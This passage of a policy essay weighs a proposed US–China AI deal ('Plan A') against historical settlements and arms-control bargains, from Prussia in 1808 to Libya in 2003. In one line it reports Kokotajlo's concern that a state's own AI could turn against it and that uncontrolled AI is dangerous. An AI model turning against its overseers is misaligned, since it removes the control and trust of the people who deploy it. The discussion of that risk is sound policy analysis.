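which requires a risk above about 23%. If Beijing thought its chance was only 20%, the two expectations would add up to 1 − c, and any risk at all would leave room for a deal. These numbers are invented, but they show that Friedman's objection is strongest when both governments are confident of winning and neither is very afraid.

Plan A expects China to agree because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. *Is it Actually a Deal?* questions this too. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, so China may not believe it is losing. A Plan A co-author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. In the model, this argument holds as long as American confidence falls when Chinese confidence rises. If Beijing becomes more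 hopeful while Washington stays sure of its lead, fewer deals are acceptable to both.

Kokotajlo argues for American self-restraint because of other dangers. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a state's own AI could turn against it, which its nuclear weapons almost certainly would not do, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to end American democracy. A president who believed this would gain from slowing down even without a Chinese concession. Friedman thinks it is too convenient to assume such a change of mind. Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a joint scheme that exposed their research and constrained their armed forces.

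Even if both sides signed, the balance of power would keep shifting during the deal. Going by Powell's argument about war, a state losing its advantage may act before the loss is complete, and Plan A would cut the American advantage in compute from 10:1 to less than 2:1. The reserve is meant to restore that advantage if the deal fails, but China would still have the published algorithms, and Davidson expects it to have caught up in chip technology by then too. He fears that a breakdown could let China become dominant, but still thinks Plan A reduces the danger from uncontrolled AI by more than it increases the danger of Chinese dominance.

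Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out the plan. An American president would need the cooperation of Congress, the courts, the states and the private owners of the data centres. China can direct companies and build quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and open disclosure. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would demand something in return for their part in the chip supply chain, while Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host data centres that could be targeted. He adds that vulnerable data centres may invite pre-emptive attack.

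The authors think adoption is unlikely. Friedman reports individual estimates of 3–15%, while the interview gives 5–20%. These figures may depend on the version of the scenario, which the project was still revising as late as 23 September, according to TIMEWELL (2026).

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that China would gain by signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would already have slowed America. That slowdown is a reason to sign but not to cheat, since China would also get it by keeping its word.

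Friedman recommends a set of measures rather than a single grand bargain: narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, dispute settlement by a third party, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. Kokotajlo has moved partly towards this view. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, he said he might regret writing a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, partly because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so it would slow too.

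Regulating first could reassure a rival because it requires sacrifice. It would also give China some of what it wants before China has promised anything in return. Kokotajlo expects the example to make a deal more likely, but a Chinese government that mainly wanted to catch up could use the time to do so. The United States could reduce that risk by setting its first limits for a short period and renewing them only if China adopted similar ones.

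## Settlements after defeat, from Prussia in 1808 to Iraq in 1991

Supporters of strict terms and of generous terms both appeal to history, often to the same peace treaty. Five settlements that followed a military defeat allow a rough test of their claims. If harsh terms cause rebuilding, the loser should begin soon after signing, and the states that lost most should try hardest. If weak enforcement causes it, rebuilding should start when inspectors or occupying troops leave. The date when rebuilding began can help to tell these explanations apart, though a new government or the collapse of the winner may matter more than the terms or their enforcement.

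All five states accepted their terms because they had lost a war, so these cases are a better guide to what happens after a settlement begins than to how a leader might obtain one.

### Prussia's hidden reserve

Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, and the peace of Tilsit a year later took almost half its territory, according to Weber's *The Reorganization of the Prussian Army After 1807*. A convention signed in Paris on 8 September 1808 set the terms of a French withdrawal. Prussia had to pay 140 million francs, which Napoleon reduced after the Russian tsar interceded, and keep its army at or below 42,000 men for ten years. Its army had numbered about 240,000 before the war.

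The convention created no body of inspectors. France relied on its diplomats and on the garrisons it kept in Prussian fortresses, who could notice new regiments more easily than how long each recruit stayed in an existing one.

Prussia's reformers used this gap. A committee under General Gerhard von Scharnhorst reorganised the army between 1807 and 1810, opening the officer corps to the middle class and tying promotion to merit (German History in Documents and Images, *Prussian General Gerhard Johann David von Scharnhorst*). Under his Krümper system, each company sent three to five trained men home every month and took in recruits to replace them. The army stayed within its limit while each company produced 36 to 60 trained civilians a year.

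Estimates of how many men this produced vary widely. A wiki article, Fandom's *Royal Prussian Army of the Napoleonic Wars*, gives a range of 30,000 to 150,000. The upper figure is hard to reconcile with the rate at which the system trained men. If all 42,000 soldiers had served in companies of 150, Prussia would have had 280 companies. If each company had trained 60 extra men a year, together they would have produced about 67,000 reservists in the four years to the end of 1812. At 36 a year, the total would have been about 40,000. Even with companies of 100, the higher total would have been only about 100,000.

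Prussia used this reserve against France only after Napoleon's army had collapsed. Early in 1812 it allied with him and sent a corps to join his invasion of Russia. The Prussian contingent made a separate truce with the Russians on 30 December, after the French retreat, and the king declared war on France the following March. The Prussian army then grew quickly, to about 358,000 by 1815.

*Testing the Narrative of Prussian Decline* (Age of Revolutions, 2021) points out that a story of defeat followed by reform has dominated histories of Napoleonic Prussia. In that story, a group of officers rebuilt the army to free their country from Napoleon's control. But *Prussian Reserve, Militia & Irregular Troops 1806–15* (Osprey Publishing) describes the army that fought from 1813 as "very much a patchwork affair" of reservists, militia and volunteer units, and that army won alongside Russia, Austria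 and Britain. The harsh terms help to explain why the officers prepared, but not why Prussia waited more than four years and then moved within three months of the French disaster in Russia.

### France's early return to the great powers

France itself received two settlements within two years. The first, in May 1814, was mild. France paid no indemnity and kept slightly more territory than it had held before the Revolution. Napoleon escaped from exile the following February, entered Paris on 20 March 1815 and ruled again until his defeat at Waterloo.

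In November 1815 the victors imposed harsher terms. France lost more territory, owed 700 million francs and had to support an occupying army of up to 150,000 men for as long as five years. It also had to help pay for fortresses beyond its borders to contain it. Louis XVIII, the Bourbon king the allies had restored, returned to the throne.

The treaty did not cap the French army or provide for arms inspectors, but the allies had troops in France and a coalition to support them. In the Treaty of Chaumont of 1814, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia had each promised to field 150,000 soldiers and to guarantee the peace against French aggression for twenty years.

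At the Congress of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, France refinanced what it owed and the allies agreed to end the occupation early, withdrawing their troops by 30 November. The French prime minister, the Duc de Richelieu, also secured France a place in the great powers' meetings. France was already rebuilding its army openly, under a law of March 1818 that provided for a peacetime strength of 240,000. In 1823 it invaded Spain to restore the Spanish king's powers, with the approval of most of its former enemies.

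A rough comparison between Prussia and France suggests that the size of the indemnity made little difference. Prussia had about five million people after Tilsit and France about thirty million, so the original indemnities came to roughly 28 francs a head in Prussia and 23 in France. Prussia went to war with France again within five years, while France accepted its borders for decades. Many French people still resented the treaties of 1815, and the country was later ruled by Napoleon III, who wanted to undo them.

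One explanation is that France soon had something to lose, because the congresses gave it a rank that it would have lost in a new war. Ikenberry includes 1815 among his examples of winners that restrained themselves through institutions. Another explanation is that France faced a coalition that outlasted the occupation, whereas Prussia had to wait for the defeat of only one empire. The failure of the mild peace of 1814 is weak evidence for the second explanation, because Napoleon's return depended heavily on soldiers loyal to him, and an ordinary government might have responded differently to lenient terms.

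### Germany's secret programmes after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to 100,000 soldiers and banned conscription, tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. Soldiers had to serve for twelve years and officers for twenty-five, which ruled out the quick rotation that Prussia had used. Germany also lost 13% of its territory and 10% of its population. Allied troops occupied the Rhineland, and German forces were to stay out of it even after the occupation ended.

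In Germany, the Military Inter-Allied Commission of Control collected information on munitions depots, fortresses and arms factories, and set the number of police. It stopped work there in February 1927. The last occupying troops left on 30 June 1930, about five years early.

Germany began to evade the limits while the inspectors were still there. Between 1921 and 1923 the army commander, Hans von Seeckt, hid soldiers in supposedly civilian labour battalions. This "Black Reichswehr" had 50,000 to 80,000 men at its peak, more than half as many as the legal army, but it dissolved after some of its members attempted a coup in October 1923. Germany then moved its most sensitive work to the Soviet Union, beyond the inspectors' reach. It ran an air school at Lipetsk from the mid-1920s, a tank school near Kazan and a chemical weapons test site. The schools trained hundreds of specialists rather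 than a mass army, and all three sites closed in 1933.

The large increase came later, on 16 March 1935, when Hitler reintroduced conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions, more than half a million men. By then the inspectors had been gone for eight years and the occupying troops for nearly five.

These dates partly fit both explanations. The secret work shows that German officers wanted to escape the limits long before Hitler took power, and that inspection did not stop them from trying. But the work stayed small while the Allies had troops in Germany. Without those early programmes, Hitler would have had fewer experienced pilots and tank officers when he began to rearm openly, so even a small secret effort can matter because it preserves skills.

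### Why Versailles failed

Keynes warned in 1919 that an impoverished Germany would seek vengeance, and later writers could point to Hitler as proof. In *The Demonization of Versailles*, Keylor (2013) rejects their argument that the victors' vindictiveness, especially over money and territory, virtually guaranteed that Germany would overthrow the settlement once it had the power. They held that Hitler would have remained a marginal agitator if the Allies had treated Germany fairly. Keylor notes that the American historians Norman Graebner and Edward Bennett defended a version of this account as recently as 2011.

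The French economist Étienne Mantoux wrote the first major reply, *The Carthaginian Peace*, which appeared in 1946 after his death in the war. He compared Keynes's forecasts with what had happened. Keynes expected German savings to fall below 2 billion marks a year, but they reached an estimated 7.6 billion in 1927. Mantoux also calculated that Hitler's annual spending on rearmament was about seven times the yearly reparations that Keynes thought Germany could not pay. The rearmament figure does not prove that Germany could have paid, because a government can pay its own arms factories in marks but must earn foreign currency through exports to pay a foreign creditor. Keynes thought earning that currency would be the hardest part.

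In 1921 the Allies announced that Germany owed 132 billion gold marks, then worth about $33 billion, and divided the debt into three classes of bonds. As the historian Sally Marks explains in *The Myths of Reparations* (1978), the largest class was a fiction, designed to persuade voters in the victorious countries that Germany would pay in full. The two real classes came to 50 billion marks, or $12.5 billion, only a quarter more than the $10 billion Keynes had proposed, though his version would have carried no interest.

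Germany eventually paid about 20 billion marks, roughly the interim payment the treaty had demanded by May 1921. Foreign loans financed most of it, and Hitler later repudiated many of them. Marks argues that Germany could have paid much more by raising its unusually low taxes. After losing to Prussia, France paid nearly as much in two years in the 1870s as Germany paid between 1919 and 1932, and did so from a smaller economy.

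In her account, Germany's payments depended on Allied pressure. In March 1921 the Allies occupied an area around Düsseldorf and took over customs posts in western Germany. Germany then paid its first billion marks in full. The Allies handed back the customs posts, and after a few small instalments Germany paid no more cash until late 1924.

Stronger pressure harmed the side applying it. The French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in 1923 isolated France. In the settlement that followed, France, now in financial crisis, gave up its right to impose sanctions if Germany defaulted. Britain had opposed large payments because it wanted Germany to recover as a trading partner, and the United States had stayed out of the treaty. A permanent inspection commission for the Rhineland was on the agenda in 1928, but France dropped it the next year to get a new reparations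 agreement.

Keylor claims that historians who studied the British and French archives agree that the terms were milder than Keynes's followers believe, and that the settlement failed because German leaders persuaded the public that it was unjust. He agrees with Marks that the Allies were wrong to set up no adequate means of enforcement and to let the German army march home in formation, which allowed Germans to believe that it had not really lost. In 1814, by contrast, the Russian tsar and his army had entered Paris.

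There is strong evidence that Germany could have paid more, but it does not show that better enforcement would have removed the desire to rearm. Keylor's own explanation depends on German resentment, though he and Keynes's followers disagree about what caused that resentment. Kinder terms might have helped if the cause was the treaty, but might have achieved little if it was a false belief about the war. The textbook *A History of World Societies* reports the stronger view, held by some historians, that Germans would not have been satisfied with any treaty imposed on them.

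The later concessions offer some support for that view. The Young Plan of 1929 lowered the payments, and the last foreign troops had left by June 1930. Yet 5.8 million Germans voted against the plan in a plebiscite in December 1929, and calls to repeal it were prominent in the election of September 1930, in which Hitler's party made its breakthrough. A defender of generous terms could reply that the concessions came ten years late and during a worsening economic crisis. The 5.8 million were also only about one voter in seven, far fewer than the plebiscite needed to pass.

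Lentin (2013) avoids choosing between the two camps, observing that the treaty neither crushed Germany nor brought it back into the family of nations. His description fits the record best. The Allies gave Germany a grievance, left it strong enough to recover, and then lost the will to enforce the treaty. The harsh terms may have contributed to that loss of will, because Keynes's book was a bestseller in the countries that would have had to enforce them.

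### Occupation and alliance after 1945

*The Lessons of the Versailles Treaty*, an opinion column in *The Daily Signal*, argues that the victors of 1945 learned from these mistakes. They demanded unconditional surrender, occupied Germany and Japan, completely disbanded both countries' armed forces, and imposed democracy in western Germany. A separate arms inspectorate would have added little, since Allied officials could enter any factory and overrule any ministry.

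The initial terms for Germany after the Second World War were harsher than those of 1919. An Allied plan of March 1946 would have held German industry to about half its 1938 level. Over the next two years, policy in the western zones changed as the United States came to see German recovery as necessary to Europe's. American aid followed, and West Germany became a state in 1949. Japan adopted a constitution in 1947 that renounced war, and regained its sovereignty in 1952.

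Japan and West Germany both rearmed, openly and with American encouragement. After the Korean War began in 1950, Japan formed a police reserve of 75,000 men, which became the Self-Defence Forces in 1954. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and raised a new army, after promising not to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on its territory. West German governments were slow to accept the loss of land to Poland, but none tried to recover it by force.

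It is hard to tell how much aid and trade contributed to this success, because too many other things changed at the same time. New governments had replaced the ones that started the war. Both countries feared the Soviet Union, which gave them a reason to want American troops nearby, and the troops stayed after the occupations ended. A leader in AI that offered a rival generous access to its models would be copying only a small part of that arrangement.

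East Germany is a partial comparison. The Soviet Union dismantled factories there, took reparations and kept the country out of the American aid programme, yet East Germany did not secretly rearm against its occupier either. Generosity therefore does not seem to have been necessary to prevent covert rebuilding while a large foreign army remained. It may, however, explain why West Germany became a willing ally, while Soviet tanks had to suppress an uprising in East Germany in 1953.

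### What Iraq gave up after 1991

Iraq kept its government after losing the 1991 Gulf War but had to accept unusually intrusive inspection. Security Council Resolution 687 banned it from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme, and the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with the rest. The sanctions imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait would remain until it complied. Iraq had previously imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of the Iraqi leadership's captured records.

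According to a talk on Iraq's weapons published by the University of Oxford (2023), the settlement treated Iraq as a defeated state with no right to resist, and inspectors could go anywhere. Iraq obstructed them from the start and refused long-term monitoring until November 1993. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported that Iraqi officials objected because they associated the inspectors' presence with continuing sanctions.

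Saddam Hussein at first wanted to rebuild in 1991. A scientist in the nuclear programme recalled an order to resume work on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The threat of renewed force changed Saddam's mind, and he ordered his officials to destroy the banned weapons and hide the evidence that they had existed.

The Survey Group reported in *Regime Strategic Intent* and the accompanying chapters of its 2004 report that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and it found no concerted effort to restart it. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in the same year. The biological programme lasted longer. Iraq expanded its plant at Al Hakam between 1992 and 1994, then gave up the programme late in 1995, when the economy was at its lowest and discovery would have endangered any hope of ending sanctions. UN inspectors supervised the plant's destruction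 in 1996.

Iraq increased its missile work after the inspectors left in 1998. It drew up plans for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, though none reached production. Iraq therefore did most of its forbidden work before inspectors exposed a programme or after they left, which supports the case for enforcement.

Strict terms did not change what Saddam wanted. The Survey Group concluded that he intended to restore some of his banned weapons once sanctions ended, although he had no written plan. Iraq kept its nuclear scientists in related jobs, stopped them from leaving the country and raised their pay in the late 1990s. The Survey Group estimated that Iraq could have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. Much of the evidence about intentions came from prisoners who feared prosecution, so it is weaker than the physical evidence. The prisoners named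 Iran as the main reason to want such weapons, which suggests that milder treatment by the United States would not have removed Saddam's motive.

Partial relief from sanctions also helped Saddam to rearm. From 1996 Iraq could sell oil under UN supervision to buy food and other civilian goods. Saddam's government took kickbacks on the programme's contracts and traded outside it, earning more than $11 billion illicitly between the early 1990s and 2003. It spent some of the money on conventional arms and on equipment with both civilian and military uses.

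### Disarmed but not believed

American officials went to war in 2003 partly because they thought Iraq still had the weapons it had destroyed twelve years earlier. They had reason to distrust Saddam. After the Gulf War, inspectors had uncovered a far larger nuclear programme than Western intelligence had suspected, so officials expected him to deceive them again.

The way Iraq disarmed made matters worse. On the advice of Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, it declared only what foreigners already knew about and destroyed the rest without witnesses. This left it without the best proof that the weapons were gone. Iraq later declared that it had filled 157 bombs with biological agents. Even after the invasion, with access to the disposal site and the people involved, the Survey Group could confirm the destruction of only about 132.

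Telling the truth later did not repair the damage, because each new admission proved that an earlier declaration had been false. After Kamil defected in 1995, Iraq disclosed much more, fearing that he had already revealed it. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how both further disclosure and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions less likely. Officials who feared Saddam also hesitated to reveal anything, even when he had authorised them to.

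Suspicion can survive a search that finds nothing, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has kept banned weapons. If inspectors find none, but would miss hidden weapons 60% of the time, the leader's estimate should fall to about 38%. The inspectors then find that records of the weapons' destruction are missing. A leader who expects this from 90% of cheats but only 30% of honest states will raise the estimate to about 64%, higher than before the search. But if an honest state would have destroyed its weapons in secret out of fear, it would lack records just as often as a cheat, and the estimate should stay at 38%.

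American analysts made several mistakes of this kind. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that an intercepted order to remove mentions of "nerve agents" was proof of obstruction. A later Pentagon study concluded that he and the intelligence agencies had misread the order, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* had earlier treated the $120 billion in oil income that Iraq had lost as a measure of how much Saddam valued his weapons, which made Iraq look guiltier the longer it endured sanctions.

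The CIA reviewed its own errors in a 2006 document, which the National Security Archive (2012), a research library in Washington, later persuaded it to release. The reviewers faulted analysts for not looking at events from Iraq's point of view. They judged that most of what Iraq was telling inspectors by the end of 1995 was accurate, according to a passage quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012).

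UNSCOM could not have removed all uncertainty even if Iraq had cooperated fully. Braut-Hegghammer (2004), in *Disarming Iraq?*, points out that UNSCOM measured disarmament in weapons and equipment, but Iraq could still rebuild with civilian machinery and its scientists' knowledge. By December 1998 the Security Council could no longer agree on how much doubt to tolerate. China, Russia and France wanted to move on to monitoring, while the United States and Britain insisted on settling the open questions about the old weapons as well. American and British air strikes that month stopped the inspections for four years.

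People still disagree about whether the leading power was too harsh or too soft. The study of Saddam's records blames a lack of assurance. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and not received "even a piece of bread" in return. By 1998 the American government had made clear that sanctions would stay for as long as he ruled, so he had nothing to gain from complying. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, draws the opposite lesson, arguing that Saddam provoked small crises in 1997 and 1998 to win compromises, which gradually weakened the inspections and loosened the sanctions.

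These accounts are compatible if they apply to different decisions. Threats led Saddam to destroy his weapons in 1991 and readmit inspectors in 2002, but could not get him to prove that he had complied when he expected the punishment to continue anyway. Sanctions also became harder to defend over time. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) describes how they deepened a humanitarian crisis among civilians who had little influence over the government.

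Even a perfect declaration might not have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides historians into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration wanted to protect the United States from Iraq's suspected weapons and links to terrorists, in which case better proof of disarmament might have kept the peace. The other holds that the administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, which would mean Saddam had good reason to doubt American promises.

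An AI rival could end up in the same position if it secretly erased its model weights because it feared being punished for admitting they existed. A settlement could reduce that risk by having inspectors witness the deletion and promising not to punish anything the rival disclosed in its first declaration. The leader would also have to say what evidence it would need to lift its sanctions, and accept that some doubt would remain.

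### Comparing the five settlements

The defeated state rebuilt on a large scale in defiance of the settlement in only two of the five cases, Prussia in 1813 and Germany in 1935. Both did so after the power or coalition enforcing the terms had weakened. The depth of the cuts is a poorer guide to whether a state will rebuild, because the most complete disarmament, in 1945, did not lead to secret rearmament. Harsh terms may still have given Prussia and Germany a motive to rebuild, since officers in both countries began to evade the limits within a few years.

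| Settlement | Depth | Inspection | Compensation | Regime change | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1808 | Army capped at 42,000; indemnity of 140 million francs | No inspectors; French garrisons | None, though France reduced the indemnity | No | Ten years planned; under five in practice | Secret reserve, then open war in 1813 |
| France, 1815 | Indemnity of 700 million francs; lost territory; no army cap | Occupying army | Readmission as a great power in 1818 | Monarchy restored | Occupation lasted three years | Open rebuilding within the settlement |
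| Germany, 1919 | Army capped at 100,000; many weapons banned; reparations | Control commission until 1927 | Lower payments and foreign loans from 1924 | Yes, through a German revolution | No end date; openly broken after 16 years | Small secret programmes, then open rearmament in 1935 |
| Germany and Japan, 1945 | Complete disarmament | Full occupation | Aid, trade and alliance for Japan and West Germany | Yes, under occupation | Japan regained sovereignty in 1952 and West Germany in 1955 | Open rearmament as American allies |
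| Iraq, 1991 | Banned weapons and long-range missiles; sanctions | Intrusive until 1998, then again in 2002–03 | Supervised oil sales from 1996 | Not until the 2003 invasion | Twelve years | Largely disarmed, but not believed, and invaded |

Five cases are too few to show which of these features determined the outcome. Even if each of the first five columns had only two possible values, there would be 32 possible combinations. The strictest enforcement also came with new governments and, in West Germany and Japan, generous aid, so we cannot tell how well any one of these would have worked alone.

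The cases are not independent either. The same wars produced the Prussian and French settlements, and the Allies of 1945 were trying not to repeat 1919. All five are famous, so the selection may leave out settlements that held quietly or failed without causing a major war. They also cannot show what would have happened under different terms. A milder Versailles might have saved German democracy, or it might have let Germany rearm sooner.

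The pace of rebuilding also makes these cases harder to apply to AI. Prussia and Germany needed years to train soldiers and make weapons, which gave the winners time to respond had they been willing. Iraq's biological programme is a closer comparison because it depended more on expertise and less on heavy industry. Iraq kept it going for about four years while inspectors were working in the country.

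## Weapons programmes limited by bargain

A state that leads in AI is more likely to bargain with its rival than to conquer it. Agreements that a state accepted while it could still refuse are therefore closer to a possible AI settlement than Versailles or the terms imposed on Iraq. Five such bargains, made between 1922 and 2015, covered battleships, biological weapons and nuclear programmes. The pressure on the restricted states ranged from the cost of a shipbuilding race to the threat of air strikes, but each still had its government, its territory and something to trade.

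### The naval ratio of 1922

The United States, Britain and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War, but by 1921 they were planning expensive new battleship fleets against one another. At a conference in Washington that November, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they stop building and scrap much of what they had begun. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The 5:5:3 ratio gave Japan the lowest limit of the three largest navies, but the United States gave up the most ships, 30 existing or planned, compared with 23 for Britain and 17 for Japan.

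Japan's naval planners thought they needed 70% of the American tonnage to win a war in the Pacific, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave them 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, accepted it because the United States could easily outbuild Japan if the talks failed. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

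In exchange, Britain and the United States agreed not to fortify new bases across much of the western Pacific. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, this left Japan dominant in those waters despite its smaller fleet, but Hughes gave up little because he expected Congress to refuse money for such bases anyway.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Governments told one another when they started and finished each large ship, and naval attachés could watch the shipyards.

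The ratio split the Japanese navy. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces the opposition mainly to officers of the Naval General Staff, who resented the Navy Ministry's policy of accepting limits. The Treaty Faction, which accepted the limits, and the Fleet Faction, which opposed them, at first argued in public through friendly journalists, as *Return to great power competition* describes. When a further treaty extended the limits to smaller warships in 1930, the chief of the Naval General Staff, Katō Kanji, resigned in protest, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed it through. After the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, the Fleet Faction became dominant and forced many of its opponents out of the navy.

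Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted an end to ratios and had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". Hull replied for the United States in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (1934) that any nation had the right not to renew, though he regretted the decision. The treaty lapsed two years later, as required by the text of Japan's notice in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935). In November 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the treaty's maximum size. Japan had withdrawn lawfully, but its later building programme made the withdrawal a breakout.

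It is unclear how much the unequal ratio contributed to Japan's decision to renounce the treaties. The ratio gave the Fleet Faction a popular grievance, but Japanese governments accepted it for twelve years, and by 1934 the economic depression and the conquest of Manchuria had changed Japanese politics. EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties* links the decision to both the demand for parity and the condemnation of Japan over Manchuria.

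Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, thought the ratio favoured Japan because it restrained a country with far more factories. Events supported him in July 1940, when Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships, more than four times the tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers that the treaty had allowed Japan. A weaker party can gain more from a cap on the leader than it loses by accepting a lower limit, but its officers may disagree.

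### The Soviet programme behind an equal ban

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States, which had already renounced them on its own in 1969, accepted the same obligations as the Soviet Union. The convention created no inspection body. A government that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

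In April 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an agency that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical network. Its scientists engineered microbes to resist antibiotics. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people at research institutes, pilot plants and factories that could switch from medicines to weapons. That is at least six times MIRI's estimate of the technical staff at the leading AI companies, though many were factory and support staff.

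Western governments had clues about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no outsider had the right to check. The programme's scale came out only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain and described an effort ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, confirmed Pasechnik's account after moving to the United States in 1992.

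By then, Biopreparat had kept its secret for fifteen years. If the yearly chance of detection were 20%, as the earlier model assumed, a programme would have less than a 4% chance of staying hidden that long. One case cannot establish the true rate, but it suggests that spies and satellites alone may detect much less than the model assumes when the forbidden work fits inside ordinary laboratories.

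Equal terms should have removed any resentment about rank, but the Soviet Union had at least two other possible motives for cheating. Alibek later said he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, until he toured their sites in December 1991 and found none. If Soviet leaders shared that belief, they cheated partly out of fear. They may also have seen an opportunity, because a weapon gives a greater advantage when everyone else has given it up. Mutual inspection could have weakened both motives by showing Moscow that the Americans were complying and by making the Soviet factories harder to hide.

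Later attempts to add inspection failed. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years amid disputes over access. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American biodefence and commercial secrets.

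### North Korea's frozen reactors

In the spring of 1994 the American government considered bombing the North Korean nuclear complex at Yongbyon. That October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework instead. North Korea froze operations at its working reactor and at the plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stayed at Yongbyon, where about 8,000 used fuel rods remained under seal.

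In return, the United States promised to organise the building of two modern reactors, less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. It would supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running, and both governments would move towards normal relations. North Korea would not have to account fully for its past plutonium work until the first new reactor was well advanced, and it would dismantle the old plants only at the end. Each side delivered in stages, so each could stop if the other did, but North Korea also kept the fuel rods and the means to process them.

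The United States soon fell behind on its commitments under the 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea. Opponents of the deal won control of Congress within weeks of its signing, oil shipments often arrived late, and Washington kept most trade sanctions until 2000. Builders did not pour the concrete foundation of the first promised reactor until August 2002.

Meanwhile, from the late 1990s, North Korea pursued a different route to the bomb by acquiring uranium enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American diplomats confronted North Korean officials about this in October 2002 and reported that they had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The United States and its partners stopped supplying the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, extracted plutonium from the stored rods and tested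 a bomb in 2006.

By 2002, the United States was late in delivering what it had promised, and North Korea was secretly working on something it had promised to forgo. The dates are consistent with two explanations. Supporters of generous terms can argue that North Korea was hedging against an unreliable partner, while their opponents can argue that it always meant to keep a way to build a bomb.

Ending the deal also removed a limit that was working. For eight years North Korea had made no new plutonium, and the two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have produced enough for dozens of bombs a year, never ran. By punishing enrichment work that was still at an early stage, Washington freed the more advanced plutonium programme from its limits. But continuing to send oil would have rewarded cheating. An AI settlement could avoid this dilemma by including smaller penalties for partial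 breaches.

### What other governments learned from Libya

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Muammar Gaddafi's officials had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States for nine months, and in October the two countries had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. People still disagree about whether Gaddafi gave up the weapons because he feared an invasion like Iraq's or mainly because he wanted to end his country's economic isolation.

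Verification was unusually simple because Libya let foreigners take the equipment away. An American aircraft flew out the most sensitive nuclear items in January 2004, and a ship carried most of the rest in March. Destroying the chemical weapons took much longer and was still unfinished in 2011. Libya's next government then found chemical munitions that Gaddafi had never declared.

The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations two years later. Gaddafi complained that he had received too little. In late 2009 Libya held up the shipment of its last highly enriched uranium to Russia for about a month, then allowed it, which left Libya with little to bargain with.

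An uprising began in February 2011, and Gaddafi's troops advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and from 19 March American, British and French aircraft attacked his forces. The NATO campaign continued until rebels killed him on 20 October. The 2003 bargain had included no security guarantee, so the intervention did not break its terms. But the United States and Britain, which had persuaded Gaddafi to disarm, had helped overthrow him within eight years.

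Within days of the first strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry described the earlier deal as a way of disarming the country before attacking it, and Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, mocked Gaddafi for handing over his nuclear equipment. In 2018 John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for North Korean disarmament, and North Korean officials angrily replied that their country was not Libya.

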